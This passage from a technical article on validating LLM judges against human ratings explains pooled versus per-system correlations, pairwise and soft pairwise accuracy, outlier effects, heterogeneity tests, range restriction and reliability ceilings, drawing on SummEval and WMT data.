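| V | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 4, 4, 6, 6 |
| W | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 7, 9, 7, 9 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |

In all three columns of scores, the system averages are 2, 5 and 8 in some order. Their variance is 6 and the variance within each system is 1, so $b_J = b_H = 6/7$.

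Judge A gives every system the right average score, but within each system its scores are uncorrelated with the human ratings. It is therefore useless for filtering any one system's outputs, even though its pooled correlation, $1 \times 6/7 + 0 \times 1/7 \approx 0.86$, would look like excellent validation.

Judge B orders each system's outputs exactly as people do, but it ranks the systems backwards. Its per-candidate correlations are all 1, and its pooled correlation is $-6/7 + 1/7 \approx -0.71$. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

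Judge B's fault is obvious here because the systems differ so much. If only a fifth of the variance in both sets of scores lay between systems, its pooled correlation would be $-0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$. A judge like A would also get 0.6 if three fifths of the variance lay between systems. A pooled correlation of 0.6 could therefore come from a judge that ranks the systems in reverse order or from one that can't tell any system's better outputs from its worse ones.

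### Good rankings from poor scores

ChatGPT's fluency scores come close to Judge A's pattern. Their mean per-candidate correlation with the experts' ratings was only about 0.12, but ChatGPT and the experts preferred the same system in 62 of the 66 pairs. Shen and colleagues determined ChatGPT's preference in each pair by comparing its scores for the two systems' summaries of each of 100 articles. The system with the higher score got one point, or each got half a point for a tie, and the system with more points overall was the preferred one. They used the same method to determine the experts' preferences from the experts' scores.

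Averaging explains how such weak scores can produce such a good ranking. If the errors in single scores are independent, the error in an average of 100 is about a tenth as large, so even a small tendency to score better systems higher becomes visible. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that recurs throughout a system's outputs.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* reports both outcomes for recent judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with users' votes on single comparisons, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30. Each comparison has only one vote, so some of that disagreement must come from noise in the votes. But each judge picked the same winner as the votes for 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where the votes showed a statistically clear winner. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, reached a clear verdict on 14 of those pairs and matched the votes on only seven.

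Agreement on single outputs is a poor guide to how well a judge ranks systems. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, compared 48 judge set-ups and found that the two abilities can diverge. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that judges ranked by how well they order systems came out in a similar order even on different systems and inputs, but ranking them by single verdicts gave a different order.

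The judging format can matter too. *Correct Looks Better* turned five benchmarks with known answers into free-form tasks and ranked models by pairwise judging. The rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the models' true accuracy. With a weak judge, pairwise judging produced much better rankings than direct scoring.

### The limit: systems of similar quality

Most of the 66 pairs in the ChatGPT study are easy because the two systems differ widely in quality. Shen and colleagues also selected 11 hard pairs. They ranked the systems by average human score across all four dimensions and paired each with the next. The table shows how many pairs each scorer judged the same way as the experts. BARTScore-CNN-PARA is another tuned version of the BARTScore metric.

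| Scorer | Pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reason-then-score | 66 | 54 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4, reason-then-score | 66 | 55 | 53 | 60 | 56 | 56 |
| BARTScore-CNN-PARA | 66 | 49 | 54 | 52 | 51 | 51.5 |
| ChatGPT, reason-then-score | 11 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, direct comparison | 11 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4, reason-then-score | 11 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6.75 |
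| BARTScore-CNN-PARA | 11 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Averaged over the dimensions, ChatGPT was right on 58.5 of the 66 pairs. It got only 7 of the 11 close pairs right, compared with 94% of the other 55. Flipping a coin would get at least 7 of 11 right 27% of the time. A coin flip is a fairer baseline than the paper's one in three, which treats a tie as a third equally likely result, because exact ties are rare after 100 articles. Showing ChatGPT both summaries at once didn't help, and neither did replacing it with GPT-4.

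Some of these failures reveal little about the judge because the experts scored the two systems almost equally. On fluency, they gave BART 49.5 points and Pegasus 50.5. Other failures are more serious, because neighbours in the overall ranking can be far apart on a single dimension. The experts rated GPT-2 at 3.63 for coherence and Bottom-Up at 2.73, while GPT-4 gave them 2.99 and 4.05. Rating hundreds more summaries probably wouldn't have reversed a difference that large.

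Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much of a metric's error in comparing systems comes from noise in the human labels, variance from having a limited number of outputs, and bias, which would remain with unlimited data. On SummEval, ROUGE disagreed with the human preference on 29.6% of system pairs, and bias alone accounted for 29.4%. Noise in the human labels had a smaller effect. Even a scorer that knew the true order of the systems would have disagreed with the observed human preferences about 4.5% of the time. The paper didn't test LLM judges, but the same split applies to their errors.

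### Grouping scores by input

Even within a single system, $r_W$ mixes agreement about the articles with agreement about the summaries. Some articles are hard for every system to summarize. A judge that gave low scores to every summary of those articles would agree with human ratings to some extent within each system, even if its scores depended only on the article.

To test correlation measures, machine-translation researchers have built metrics that ignore the translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) uses data from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition for translation metrics. One test metric in that data uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. For English to German, its pooled Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.262, higher than 0.201 for BERTScore and 0.149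 for BLEU, two widely used metrics that do use the translation.

Correlating across systems within each input removes this credit, so the source-only metric gets zero. But each of those correlations has only one point per system. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a trivial error, that translation becomes an extreme outlier and determines the correlation.

Dilanni and Deutsch propose pairwise difference Pearson (PDP) instead. For each input, it takes the difference between the scores of every two systems, then pools the differences from all inputs and computes a single correlation:

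$$\text{PDP} = r\big(\{x_{ij} - x_{i'j}\},\ \{z_{ij} - z_{i'j}\}\big)$$

with $i$ and $i'$ running over all ordered pairs of systems and $j$ over all inputs. When every system has answered every input, this is the same as subtracting each input's average from its scores and correlating what is left. PDP is therefore $r_W$ with inputs in place of systems.

Dilanni and Deutsch tested PDP by treating new rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics, because they expected people to beat any automatic scorer. For English to German in the 2023 data, PDP ranked the two human rounds first and second, while a rank-based alternative ranked them fifth and eighth. Like any Pearson correlation, PDP is still sensitive to a single extreme score.

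The two invented judges get very different results across the measures. Pairwise accuracy here is the share of system pairs in which the judge and people prefer the same system.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.86 | -0.71 | Filtering a mixture of these systems' outputs |
| Per-candidate correlation | 0 | 1 | Filtering one system's outputs |
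| Correlation by input, or PDP | 1 | -1 | Choosing between different systems' outputs for the same input |
| System-level correlation | 1 | -1 | Ranking systems, if the size of the gaps matters |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1 | 0 | Choosing between two systems |

The pooled correlation is appropriate when a company receives equal numbers of texts from these three systems and wants to keep the best ones, because choosing them depends partly on knowing that W is usually better than U. The figure no longer applies if the mixture changes.

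Judge A gets a perfect score by input because it can pick the best of three answers from three systems, but it can't pick the best of several answers that one system wrote to the same question. Testing a judge on this requires several rated answers per question from the same system, which SummEval doesn't have.

The pooled correlation's main advantage is that it ranks scorers more repeatably. Gao and colleagues repeatedly split the inputs of 30 sets of human ratings into random halves, ranked 32 scorers on each half, and compared the two rankings. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.774 when they were based on the pooled Pearson correlation, the highest of the 12 measures tested, and 0.486 when they were based on the system-level Kendall correlation. The pooled correlation is more repeatable because it uses every score as a separate data point. But this doesn't help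 someone whose decision depends on only one of the two kinds of agreement it mixes. Deviyani and Diaz, in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, point out that people usually apply a metric to a narrow set of outputs, perhaps from one model, and that general statements about its quality may not apply there.

### Pairwise accuracy and soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is Kendall's $\tau$ on a different scale. Without ties,

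$$\tau = 2 \times \text{PA} - 1$$

so ChatGPT's 62 of 66 pairs on fluency is a pairwise accuracy of 0.94 and a $\tau$ of 0.88. It matches the decision people most often make with system scores, namely which of two systems to use. But it treats a coin-flip between near-equals like a blunder between systems far apart, and with few systems it can take only a few values. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, found that 21 translation metrics shared just 11 different accuracies on one WMT test set.

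Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, also considers how sure the scorer and the people are. For each pair of systems, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on some inputs, recalculates the difference between their averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that system $i$ is clearly better than system $j$, a value near 1 means that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 means that the data can't separate them. With $p^h_{ij}$ from the human scores and $p^m_{ij}$ from the judge's or metric's,

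$$\text{SPA} = \binom{k}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Some invented p-values show where the two measures part.

| Human p | Judge p | Credit in pairwise accuracy | Credit in soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |

In the last row, people and the judge favor different systems, but only barely, so the judge loses very little. In the third row, the judge picks the same system as people but with far too much confidence.

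Over six WMT test sets, soft pairwise accuracy found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than ordinary pairwise accuracy, and WMT adopted it as its official system-level measure in 2024. It suits decisions in which "no clear difference" is an acceptable answer, such as whether to replace a system already in use. However, its p-values depend on the number of outputs. With a very large test set, nearly all of them approach 0 or 1, and the measure becomes nearly the same as the ordinary version.

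### Outlier systems

One or two very bad systems can produce a high system-level correlation on their own, since almost any scorer will put them at the bottom. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that the metric YiSi-2 had a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings on 22 English–German translation systems from WMT 2019, but only -0.01 when two outliers were removed.

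To find outliers, they use the median and the median absolute deviation, which extreme values hardly affect. With $s$ standing for the systems' average human scores, a system is an outlier if

$$\frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.483 \times \text{median}(|s - \text{median}(s)|)} > 2.5$$

The rule uses only human scores, because a system on which the metric and people disagree sharply may be evidence of a fault in the metric and should stay in the analysis.

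The rule flags Improve-abs, GPT-2 and Bottom-Up as outliers in ChatGPT's consistency scores. The system-level Pearson correlation is 0.97 with all 12 systems and 0.69 without these three. With only nine systems left, the 95% interval around 0.69 is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.93. Outliers affect pairwise accuracy too, but less. By average score, ChatGPT correctly ordered all 30 pairs of systems that include an outlier and 26 of the other 36.

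Outliers can also lower a correlation. YiSi-2 scored one poor Gujarati–English system far too highly, and removing that system raised the metric's correlation with human ratings from -0.57 to 0.82. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. Correlations over small groups of similar systems are also unreliable. BLEU ranked the second- to fifth-place German–English systems in the same order as human raters did, but its correlation with human ratings of the top four was -1.

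A bad system in the validation set also raises the pooled correlation, because it increases the shares of variance that lie between systems. The variance of the 12 systems' average human scores for consistency falls from 0.335 to 0.013 when the three outliers are removed. If removing weak systems reduced both $b_J$ and $b_H$ in the Qwen example to 0.05, and $r_B$ and $r_W$ stayed at 0.95 and 0.39, the pooled correlation would drop from 0.605 to 0.42, although the judge would be just as good at ranking systems and at telling apart the outputs of each one.

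## Checking whether the variation is real

A judge's correlation with human ratings can differ widely between systems even if the judge treats them all alike, for reasons that can each be tested. Chance produces some spread when each correlation is based on only 100 outputs. If a system's outputs are all about equally good, almost any judge's correlation on them will be low. Human ratings can also be so noisy, or the right rating so unclear, that no judge could match them closely.

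### Sampling error

Fisher's transformation puts correlations on a scale where their margin of error hardly depends on their size:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+P_i}{1-P_i}$$

With $n$ independent outputs, $F_i$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For 100 outputs that is 0.102, so the 95% interval is $F_i \pm 0.20$. Reversing the transformation converts the interval's endpoints back into correlations. ChatGPT's correlation for consistency was -0.086 on T5, with an interval from -0.28 to 0.11. On GPT-2 it was 0.528, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.66.

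Those intervals are far apart, but T5 and GPT-2 are the lowest and highest of 12 systems, and the extremes of 12 noisy numbers are usually far apart. If all 12 true correlations were equal, the gap between the highest and lowest $F_i$ would still average about 0.33, and for ChatGPT's coherence scores it is 0.32.

Cochran's heterogeneity statistic uses all the systems instead of the two extremes. Its usual name is $Q$, but it has nothing to do with the quality averages $Q_i$, so it has its own subscript here:

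$$Q_{\text{het}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (n-3)\,(F_i - \bar{F})^2$$

If the true correlations are all equal, $Q_{\text{het}}$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With 12 systems it then averages 11 and exceeds 19.7 only 5% of the time. A larger value also gives an estimate of the standard deviation $\tau$ of the true correlations, on Fisher's scale:

$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q_{\text{het}} - (k-1)}{(n-3)(k-1)}$$

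Shen and colleagues didn't run this test. The values below come from applying the two formulas to the Spearman correlations they published for each system using the reason-then-score prompt.

| Judge and dimension | $Q_{\text{het}}$ | Degrees of freedom | p-value | Estimated $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, coherence | 11.9 | 11 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, relevance | 19.1 | 11 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
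| ChatGPT, fluency | 26.7 | 11 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| ChatGPT, consistency | 41.8 | 11 | <0.001 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, coherence | 29.1 | 11 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4, relevance | 34.5 | 11 | <0.001 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4, fluency | 23.9 | 11 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4, consistency | 35.4 | 10 | <0.001 | 0.16 |

ChatGPT's correlations for coherence vary no more than expected by chance, and the variation in its relevance correlations falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Its fluency and consistency correlations vary too much for chance alone to explain. So do GPT-4's correlations on all four dimensions, including coherence, where they are more spread out than ChatGPT's.

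A low $Q_{\text{het}}$ doesn't prove that agreement is the same across systems. With only 12 systems, ChatGPT's coherence results are compatible with any $\tau$ from 0 to about 0.15, and the upper end of that range is nearly as large as the estimate for consistency.

Recomputing $Q_{\text{het}}$ without certain systems also shows whether a high value depends on them. Without GPT-2 and Improve-abs, the two systems with the lowest human scores for consistency, ChatGPT's value drops from 41.8 to 14.8 on 9 degrees of freedom (p = 0.10). Most of the evidence that ChatGPT's agreement really varies therefore comes from the contrast between these two systems and the rest. GPT-4's value without the same two systems is still 31.1 on 8 degrees of freedom.

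All these figures are approximate. Spearman's coefficient varies slightly more between samples than Pearson's. The common correction for this, dividing $Q_{\text{het}}$ by 1.06, changes none of the conclusions. Many tied scores make the approximation less accurate, especially for consistency. The formula also treats the systems' outputs as independent, although all the systems summarized the same 100 articles. If ChatGPT misjudges every summary of an article, the 12 correlations tend to rise and fall together, and $Q_{\text{het}}$ understates the real variation.

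A bootstrap handles the shared articles better. It draws 100 articles at random with replacement, keeps all 12 summaries of each one, recomputes the correlations, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) resample documents this way in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* to get intervals for system-level correlations. On SummEval, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2 ran from -0.09 to 0.84.

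Someone planning a validation can use the same standard error to choose a sample size. An interval of ±0.1 requires about 390 rated outputs per system, and ±0.05 requires about 1,540. With 100 outputs from each of two systems, their $F_i$ must differ by at least 0.28 for the difference to be significant. For example, if the correlation is 0.30 on one system, a higher correlation on the other would need to be at least 0.53.

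### A narrow range of quality

A judge can make errors of exactly the same size on two systems and still have a much lower correlation on one of them. Suppose a judge's score is a straight-line function of the human score plus an error of constant size. If the judge's scores have a variance of 1 and correlate at $r$ with the human scores, then $r^2$ of that variance comes from differences in human score and $1-r^2$ comes from errors. Now take a system whose human scores have only $u$ times the standard deviation. The first part shrinks to $r^2u^2$ and the errors stay as they were, so the correlation becomes

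$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $u = 0.3$, this is $0.15/\sqrt{0.7725} \approx 0.17$.

| $u$ | $r'$ if $r = 0.5$ | $r'$ if $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Scores for a system that averages near the top of a five-point scale must vary little. Five of the 12 abstractive systems in SummEval average above 4.9 for consistency. Scores between 1 and 5 with an average of $m$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{(5-m)(m-1)}$. This limit is 1.98 for Improve-abs, which averages 3.27, and 0.49 for BART, which averages 4.94. At most four of BART's 100 summaries can have scored below 4.

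This could be enough to explain the negative meta-correlation for consistency, with no change in how well ChatGPT judges. ChatGPT's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.488 on Improve-abs. If the standard deviation of BART's scores were a fifth of that for Improve-abs, the formula would predict a correlation of 0.11 for BART. The observed correlation was -0.052, with an interval from -0.25 to 0.15, which includes the predicted value.

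Experiments on narrower ranges show the same drop. *Beyond Correlation* (Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines, 2024) simulated 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.80 and split them into three equal groups along one variable, and the correlation within the groups fell sharply. For normally distributed data, the formula gives about 0.58 in the outer groups and 0.31 in the middle one. On real speech recordings, correlations between automatic quality scores and human ratings also dropped when the recordings were all of similar quality, whether bad or excellent.

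Peyrard (2019) found that summarization metrics agree less with each other on high-scoring summaries, which is similar to the claim about LLM judges. But that analysis compared the full range of scores with the top part alone, so the range narrowed as the level rose. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) tested the finding in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They generated several hundred summaries per news article, split each article's range of scores into equal thirds, and measured agreement within each third. For the metrics BERTScore and MoverScore, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.75 over the full range, 0.49 in the bottom third, 0.51 in the middle and 0.39 at the top. Other pairs of metrics also agreed less within each third, with no consistent trend from bottom to top, so the width of the range mattered more than its level. But the study compared metrics only with each other,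 so it doesn't show that agreement with people follows the same pattern.

Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with human ratings at the level of whole systems. When two systems differed by less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, the metric's ranking of the pair had almost no correlation with the human ranking. That is also the average improvement reported for a new system in the recent papers they surveyed.

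The formula can estimate how much a narrow range could affect a correlation, but using it to correct each system's correlation rarely helps, because the correction magnifies the sampling error too. For example, if the observed correlation on 100 outputs is 0.05, with an interval from -0.15 to 0.24, and $u$ is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 0.24, with an interval from -0.60 to 0.78. The formula's assumptions also fail near the top of the scale. A judge can't overrate a summary that deserves a 5, so its errors there can't have the same distribution as in the middle.

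### When the judge runs out of scale

A narrow range of human scores doesn't explain GPT-4's results for relevance as easily, and relevance is where the meta-correlation was most extreme. The experts' average relevance scores ranged from 3.15 to 4.26, well below the top of the scale, while GPT-4's scores bunched near the top. For the four systems the experts rated highest on relevance (Pegasus, BART, T5 and Unified-ext-abs), GPT-4's averages were between 4.95 and 4.97, and the experts' were between 3.85 and 4.26.

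Ninety-five fives and five fours would average 4.95. Even if the five fours went to the five summaries that the experts rated lowest, and the experts' scores had no ties, the Spearman correlation would be only about 0.38. In general, if a judge gives a share $p$ of outputs one score and the rest another, its Spearman correlation with untied human scores can't exceed about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. GPT-4's correlations on the four systems were between 0.005 and 0.21. Ties therefore don't explain all of the shortfall, but they would have kept the correlations low even if GPT-4 had made no other errors.

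When a system has a low per-candidate correlation, the first step is to plot both the human and the judge scores for it. If the human scores cluster near the top of the scale, there was little for the judge to detect, but if only the judge's scores do, the judge missed differences that people saw. A finer scale or direct comparisons might fix the second problem, but not the first.

Judges can also avoid the ends of the scale. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, plotted the coherence scores that Mistral Large 2 gave the SummEval summaries. The model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. Its overall Spearman correlation of 0.56 does not show this.

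Very small samples make a narrow range even more misleading. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compared GPT-4o's grading with human grading of several models' answers to Japanese school tests. For the Japanese-language test, the correlation between the models' human-graded and judge-graded accuracy was near zero, and it was -0.598 without the open-weight models. The test had only four open-ended questions, and human graders marked about 25% of each model's answers correct. The study attributes the result to both the small number of questions and the narrow range, and such data can't show whether GPT-4o is a bad judge of Japanese.

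### Noise in the human ratings

Even a perfect judge wouldn't correlate perfectly with human scores, because those scores contain error. Reliability is the share of their variance that would reappear if equally qualified people rated the same outputs again. Let $V_t$ be the variance of the outputs' true scores, $V_e$ the variance of one rater's errors and $m$ the number of raters whose scores are averaged. If the raters' errors are independent,

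$$R = \frac{V_t}{V_t + V_e/m}$$

A judge that always gave the true score would have a correlation of $\sqrt{R}$ with the human average. This is the reliability ceiling.

The ceiling falls when outputs are alike, because $V_t$ shrinks while the raters' errors may not. With $V_t = 1$, $V_e = 0.6$ and three raters, $R$ is 0.83 and the ceiling is 0.91. For a system with more similar outputs, where $V_t = 0.1$ and the other values are unchanged, $R$ is 0.33 and the ceiling is 0.58. A ceiling computed over all systems together can therefore be far too high for one system.

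Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a way to estimate the ceiling from a single round of ratings, even if some outputs have more ratings than others. For each output, take the variance of its individual ratings and divide by the number of raters. Average the results over all outputs to get the noise variance, $\bar{V}_{\text{noise}}$. Then

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\bar{V}_{\text{noise}}}{V_{\text{human}}}}$$

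where $V_{\text{human}}$ is the variance of the outputs' average human scores. Cumlin recommends at least 50 outputs with three or more ratings each. To check the method, the study split the ratings in four datasets into two halves. The square of the ceiling from one half should match the correlation between the halves. For a set of speech clips these were 0.798 and 0.801, and for another they were 0.258 and 0.297.

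Cumlin then applied the ceiling to an automatic scorer of speech quality, and the last column below divides the scorer's correlation by the ceiling.

| Recordings | Correlation with people | Ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

Clean recordings, like the outputs of a strong system, are all fairly good. The ceiling was lower for them, but the scorer's correlation fell further than the ceiling did, so rater noise explains only part of the drop. Dividing the correlation by the ceiling corrects only for that noise. The scorer's errors also lower the correlation more when the recordings are similar in quality, so a lower ratio doesn't prove that those errors were larger.

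In SummEval, rater noise is probably a minor cause of low per-candidate correlations. The experts' ratings are least reliable for relevance, where Narayanan estimates the reliability of their average at 0.713 across all systems, so 28.7% of its variance is noise. About 82% of the variance lies within systems. Nearly all the noise does too, because rater errors largely cancel in a system's average over 100 summaries. The typical reliability within one system is therefore about $1 - 0.287/0.821 = 0.65$, which limits a judge's correlation with the ratings to about 0.81, the square root of the reliability. ChatGPT's mean per-candidate correlation for relevance was well below that ceiling, at 0.34. The ceiling could still be much lower for a particular system, and the dataset's individual ratings could be used to estimate it for each one.

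The standard deviation of the experts' consistency ratings of the same summary averaged 0.34 for Improve-abs and 0.02 for BART, so their disagreement shrank along with the range. But the experts' final scores aren't independent. The three experts may share errors that comparing their scores can't reveal, so the true ceiling may be lower than the estimate.

People sometimes compare a judge with a typical human rater instead. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses both this benchmark, which correlates each rater with the average of the others, and the ceiling for an ideal predictor. Individual raters are noisy too, so a judge that beats the first benchmark may still be well short of the second. According to the study, sampling noise can also push a model's observed correlation above either figure. With 100 outputs per system, a judge could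 exceed its ceiling on one system by luck.

### Agreement when raters are unsure

Elangovan and colleagues tested the effect of human uncertainty by separating summaries that all three SummEval experts rated the same from those that got three different ratings. The experts were unanimous on 12% of summaries for coherence and 14% for relevance. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's median rating and the experts' median. G-Eval is a GPT-4 judge with a published prompt.

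| Judge | Coherence, unanimous | Coherence, all different | Relevance, unanimous | Relevance, all different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The judges' relevance scores agree much better with human ratings on summaries where people agree with each other, but the difference is small for coherence. A system with more summaries that experts disagree on could therefore have a lower per-candidate correlation for relevance, even if the judge is equally reliable for every system.

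But the comparison mixes the effect of certainty with that of range. The same study found that ratings of 1 and 5 are more certain than those in between, so unanimous summaries are more likely to be rated at the ends of the scale, and a wider range of ratings raises the correlation by itself. Separating the two effects would require comparing unanimous and disputed summaries with the same distribution of median ratings.

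Uncertain human ratings can also make a judge look better than it is. If the test is whether a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, it is easiest to pass where people agree least. On MNLI, a dataset in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, the human raters' agreement with each other was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, and Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the human majority was 0.72, so Claude looked as good as a person. However, on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, its agreement with them was only 0.83. Some gap was inevitable because human agreement on those items is perfect by construction, but 0.83 still means that Claude got a fair number of clear cases wrong. On the most disputed items, human agreement was close to zero (0.04), while Claude's agreement with the majority was 0.37.

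### When more than one rating is reasonable

Some disagreement isn't error, because a comment can be toxic on one reasonable reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Raters normally have to pick one answer, even if they find two acceptable. They could instead mark every answer they consider reasonable, and the paper calls those answers a response set.

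Suppose a person and an LLM judge each consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment. If they have to choose one, the person may pick "toxic" and the judge "not toxic". The validation then counts an error, even though both would accept the same labels. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal which labels a rater considers reasonable unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one is, for example by offering a "maybe" option and explaining when to use it.

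One study tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, asking each model for both a forced choice and a response set, which lists every rating it would accept. The models settled unclear cases very differently. For fluency in SummEval, a judge that had chosen a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

These habits can change which judge looks best. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. Mistral Small ranked first when judges were compared with human response sets, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with human ones. However, the datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers modeled the human response sets under a range of assumptions about how people settle unclear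 cases. The reversal therefore rests on plausible assumptions rather than observed response sets.

The study compared judges but didn't break down its results by the system being rated. The same mechanism could still produce uneven agreement across systems if one system writes more borderline outputs than another. Raters can check this with little extra work by marking every acceptable rating on a small sample of each system's outputs, in addition to their usual single rating. In the study's experiments, 100 outputs with both kinds of rating were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

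### Why a range effect still matters, and how to test for one

For someone filtering BART's summaries with ChatGPT, it matters little whether ChatGPT's scores correlate weakly with human ratings because it judges these summaries less accurately or because the summaries are so similar in quality. In that sense, Shen and colleagues' warning about using LLM judges on strong systems holds even if range restriction explains the whole pattern.

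Their stronger conclusion, that the judges themselves become less reliable as systems improve, needs more evidence. If the narrow range of human scores explains the lower correlation, ChatGPT's errors on BART are no larger than on Improve-abs, and work on improving how it judges BART would be wasted. There is also less to gain from choosing among BART's summaries, because they average 4.94 out of 5 and even a perfect filter could add only 0.06 points. But if a single invented fact in a published summary would be a serious problem, the developer should look past the average and measure what share of the rare bad summaries the judge catches. A correlation over 100 mostly perfect summaries is a poor measure of that.

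One way to test whether the judge's accuracy really differs between systems is to compare its scores on summaries that people rated the same. Among all summaries rated 4, for example, we can measure how widely the judge's scores vary for each system, then repeat this at other ratings. If the scatter is the same for weak and strong systems at every rating, the lower correlations on strong systems come from their narrower range of quality. If the scatter is wider for strong systems, their outputs are harder for the judge to score.

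Another way is to match the samples by taking the same number of outputs from each system at each level of human score, then recomputing the correlations and $Q_{\text{het}}$. This isn't possible for consistency in SummEval, because BART has at most four summaries that score below 4. At that rate, collecting 50 such summaries would require rating at least 1,250 BART summaries. Human raters could reduce the work by quickly screening a large batch and fully rating only a balanced selection. The selection shouldn't be based on the judge's scores, because that would itself change the correlation.

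Ragano and colleagues propose a measure that depends less on the range of quality. Their constrained concordance index considers only pairs of outputs whose human ratings have 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap, and is the share of those pairs that the scorer puts in the right order. When they narrowed the range of quality, the index changed much less than the correlations did. But it needs many raters per output. With three raters and the typical disagreement on coherence in SummEval (a standard deviation of about 0.6), two summaries would have to differ by about three points on the five-point scale for their intervals not to overlap. Few pairs from one good system would differ that much, so a validation that uses this index should plan for more raters as well as more outputs.

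## Finding systems that a judge overrates or underrates

Suppose ten systems are equally good, and a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with human scores on each of them, but the judge adds half a standard deviation to every score it gives one system. The correlation for that system stays at 0.60, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, and the correlation pooled across all ten systems drops only to 0.59. Yet the judge now ranks that system first, even though it is no better than the others. Finding this kind of error requires comparing the judge's average score with the average human score for each system.

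### Converting judge scores to the human scale

Judges and people often use different scales, or use the same scale differently, so subtracting one average from the other isn't enough to show which systems a judge overrates or underrates. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) convert the automatic scores to the human scale before comparing them. They developed the method for translation metrics, but it works for any scorer if some of each system's outputs also have human scores.

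Let $f_G(x)$ be the average human score of all outputs, from any system, that the judge scored $x$. Let $f_i(x)$ be the same average for system $i$ alone. The expected deviation of system $i$ is the average gap between the two curves over that system's outputs:

$$\text{ED}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} f_G(x_{ij}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} f_i(x_{ij})$$

The second term is simply the system's average human score, so in practice only $f_G$ is needed. A positive value means the judge overrates the system, and a negative value means it underrates it. SysDep is the gap between the two extremes:

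$$\text{SysDep} = \max_i \text{ED}_i - \min_i \text{ED}_i$$

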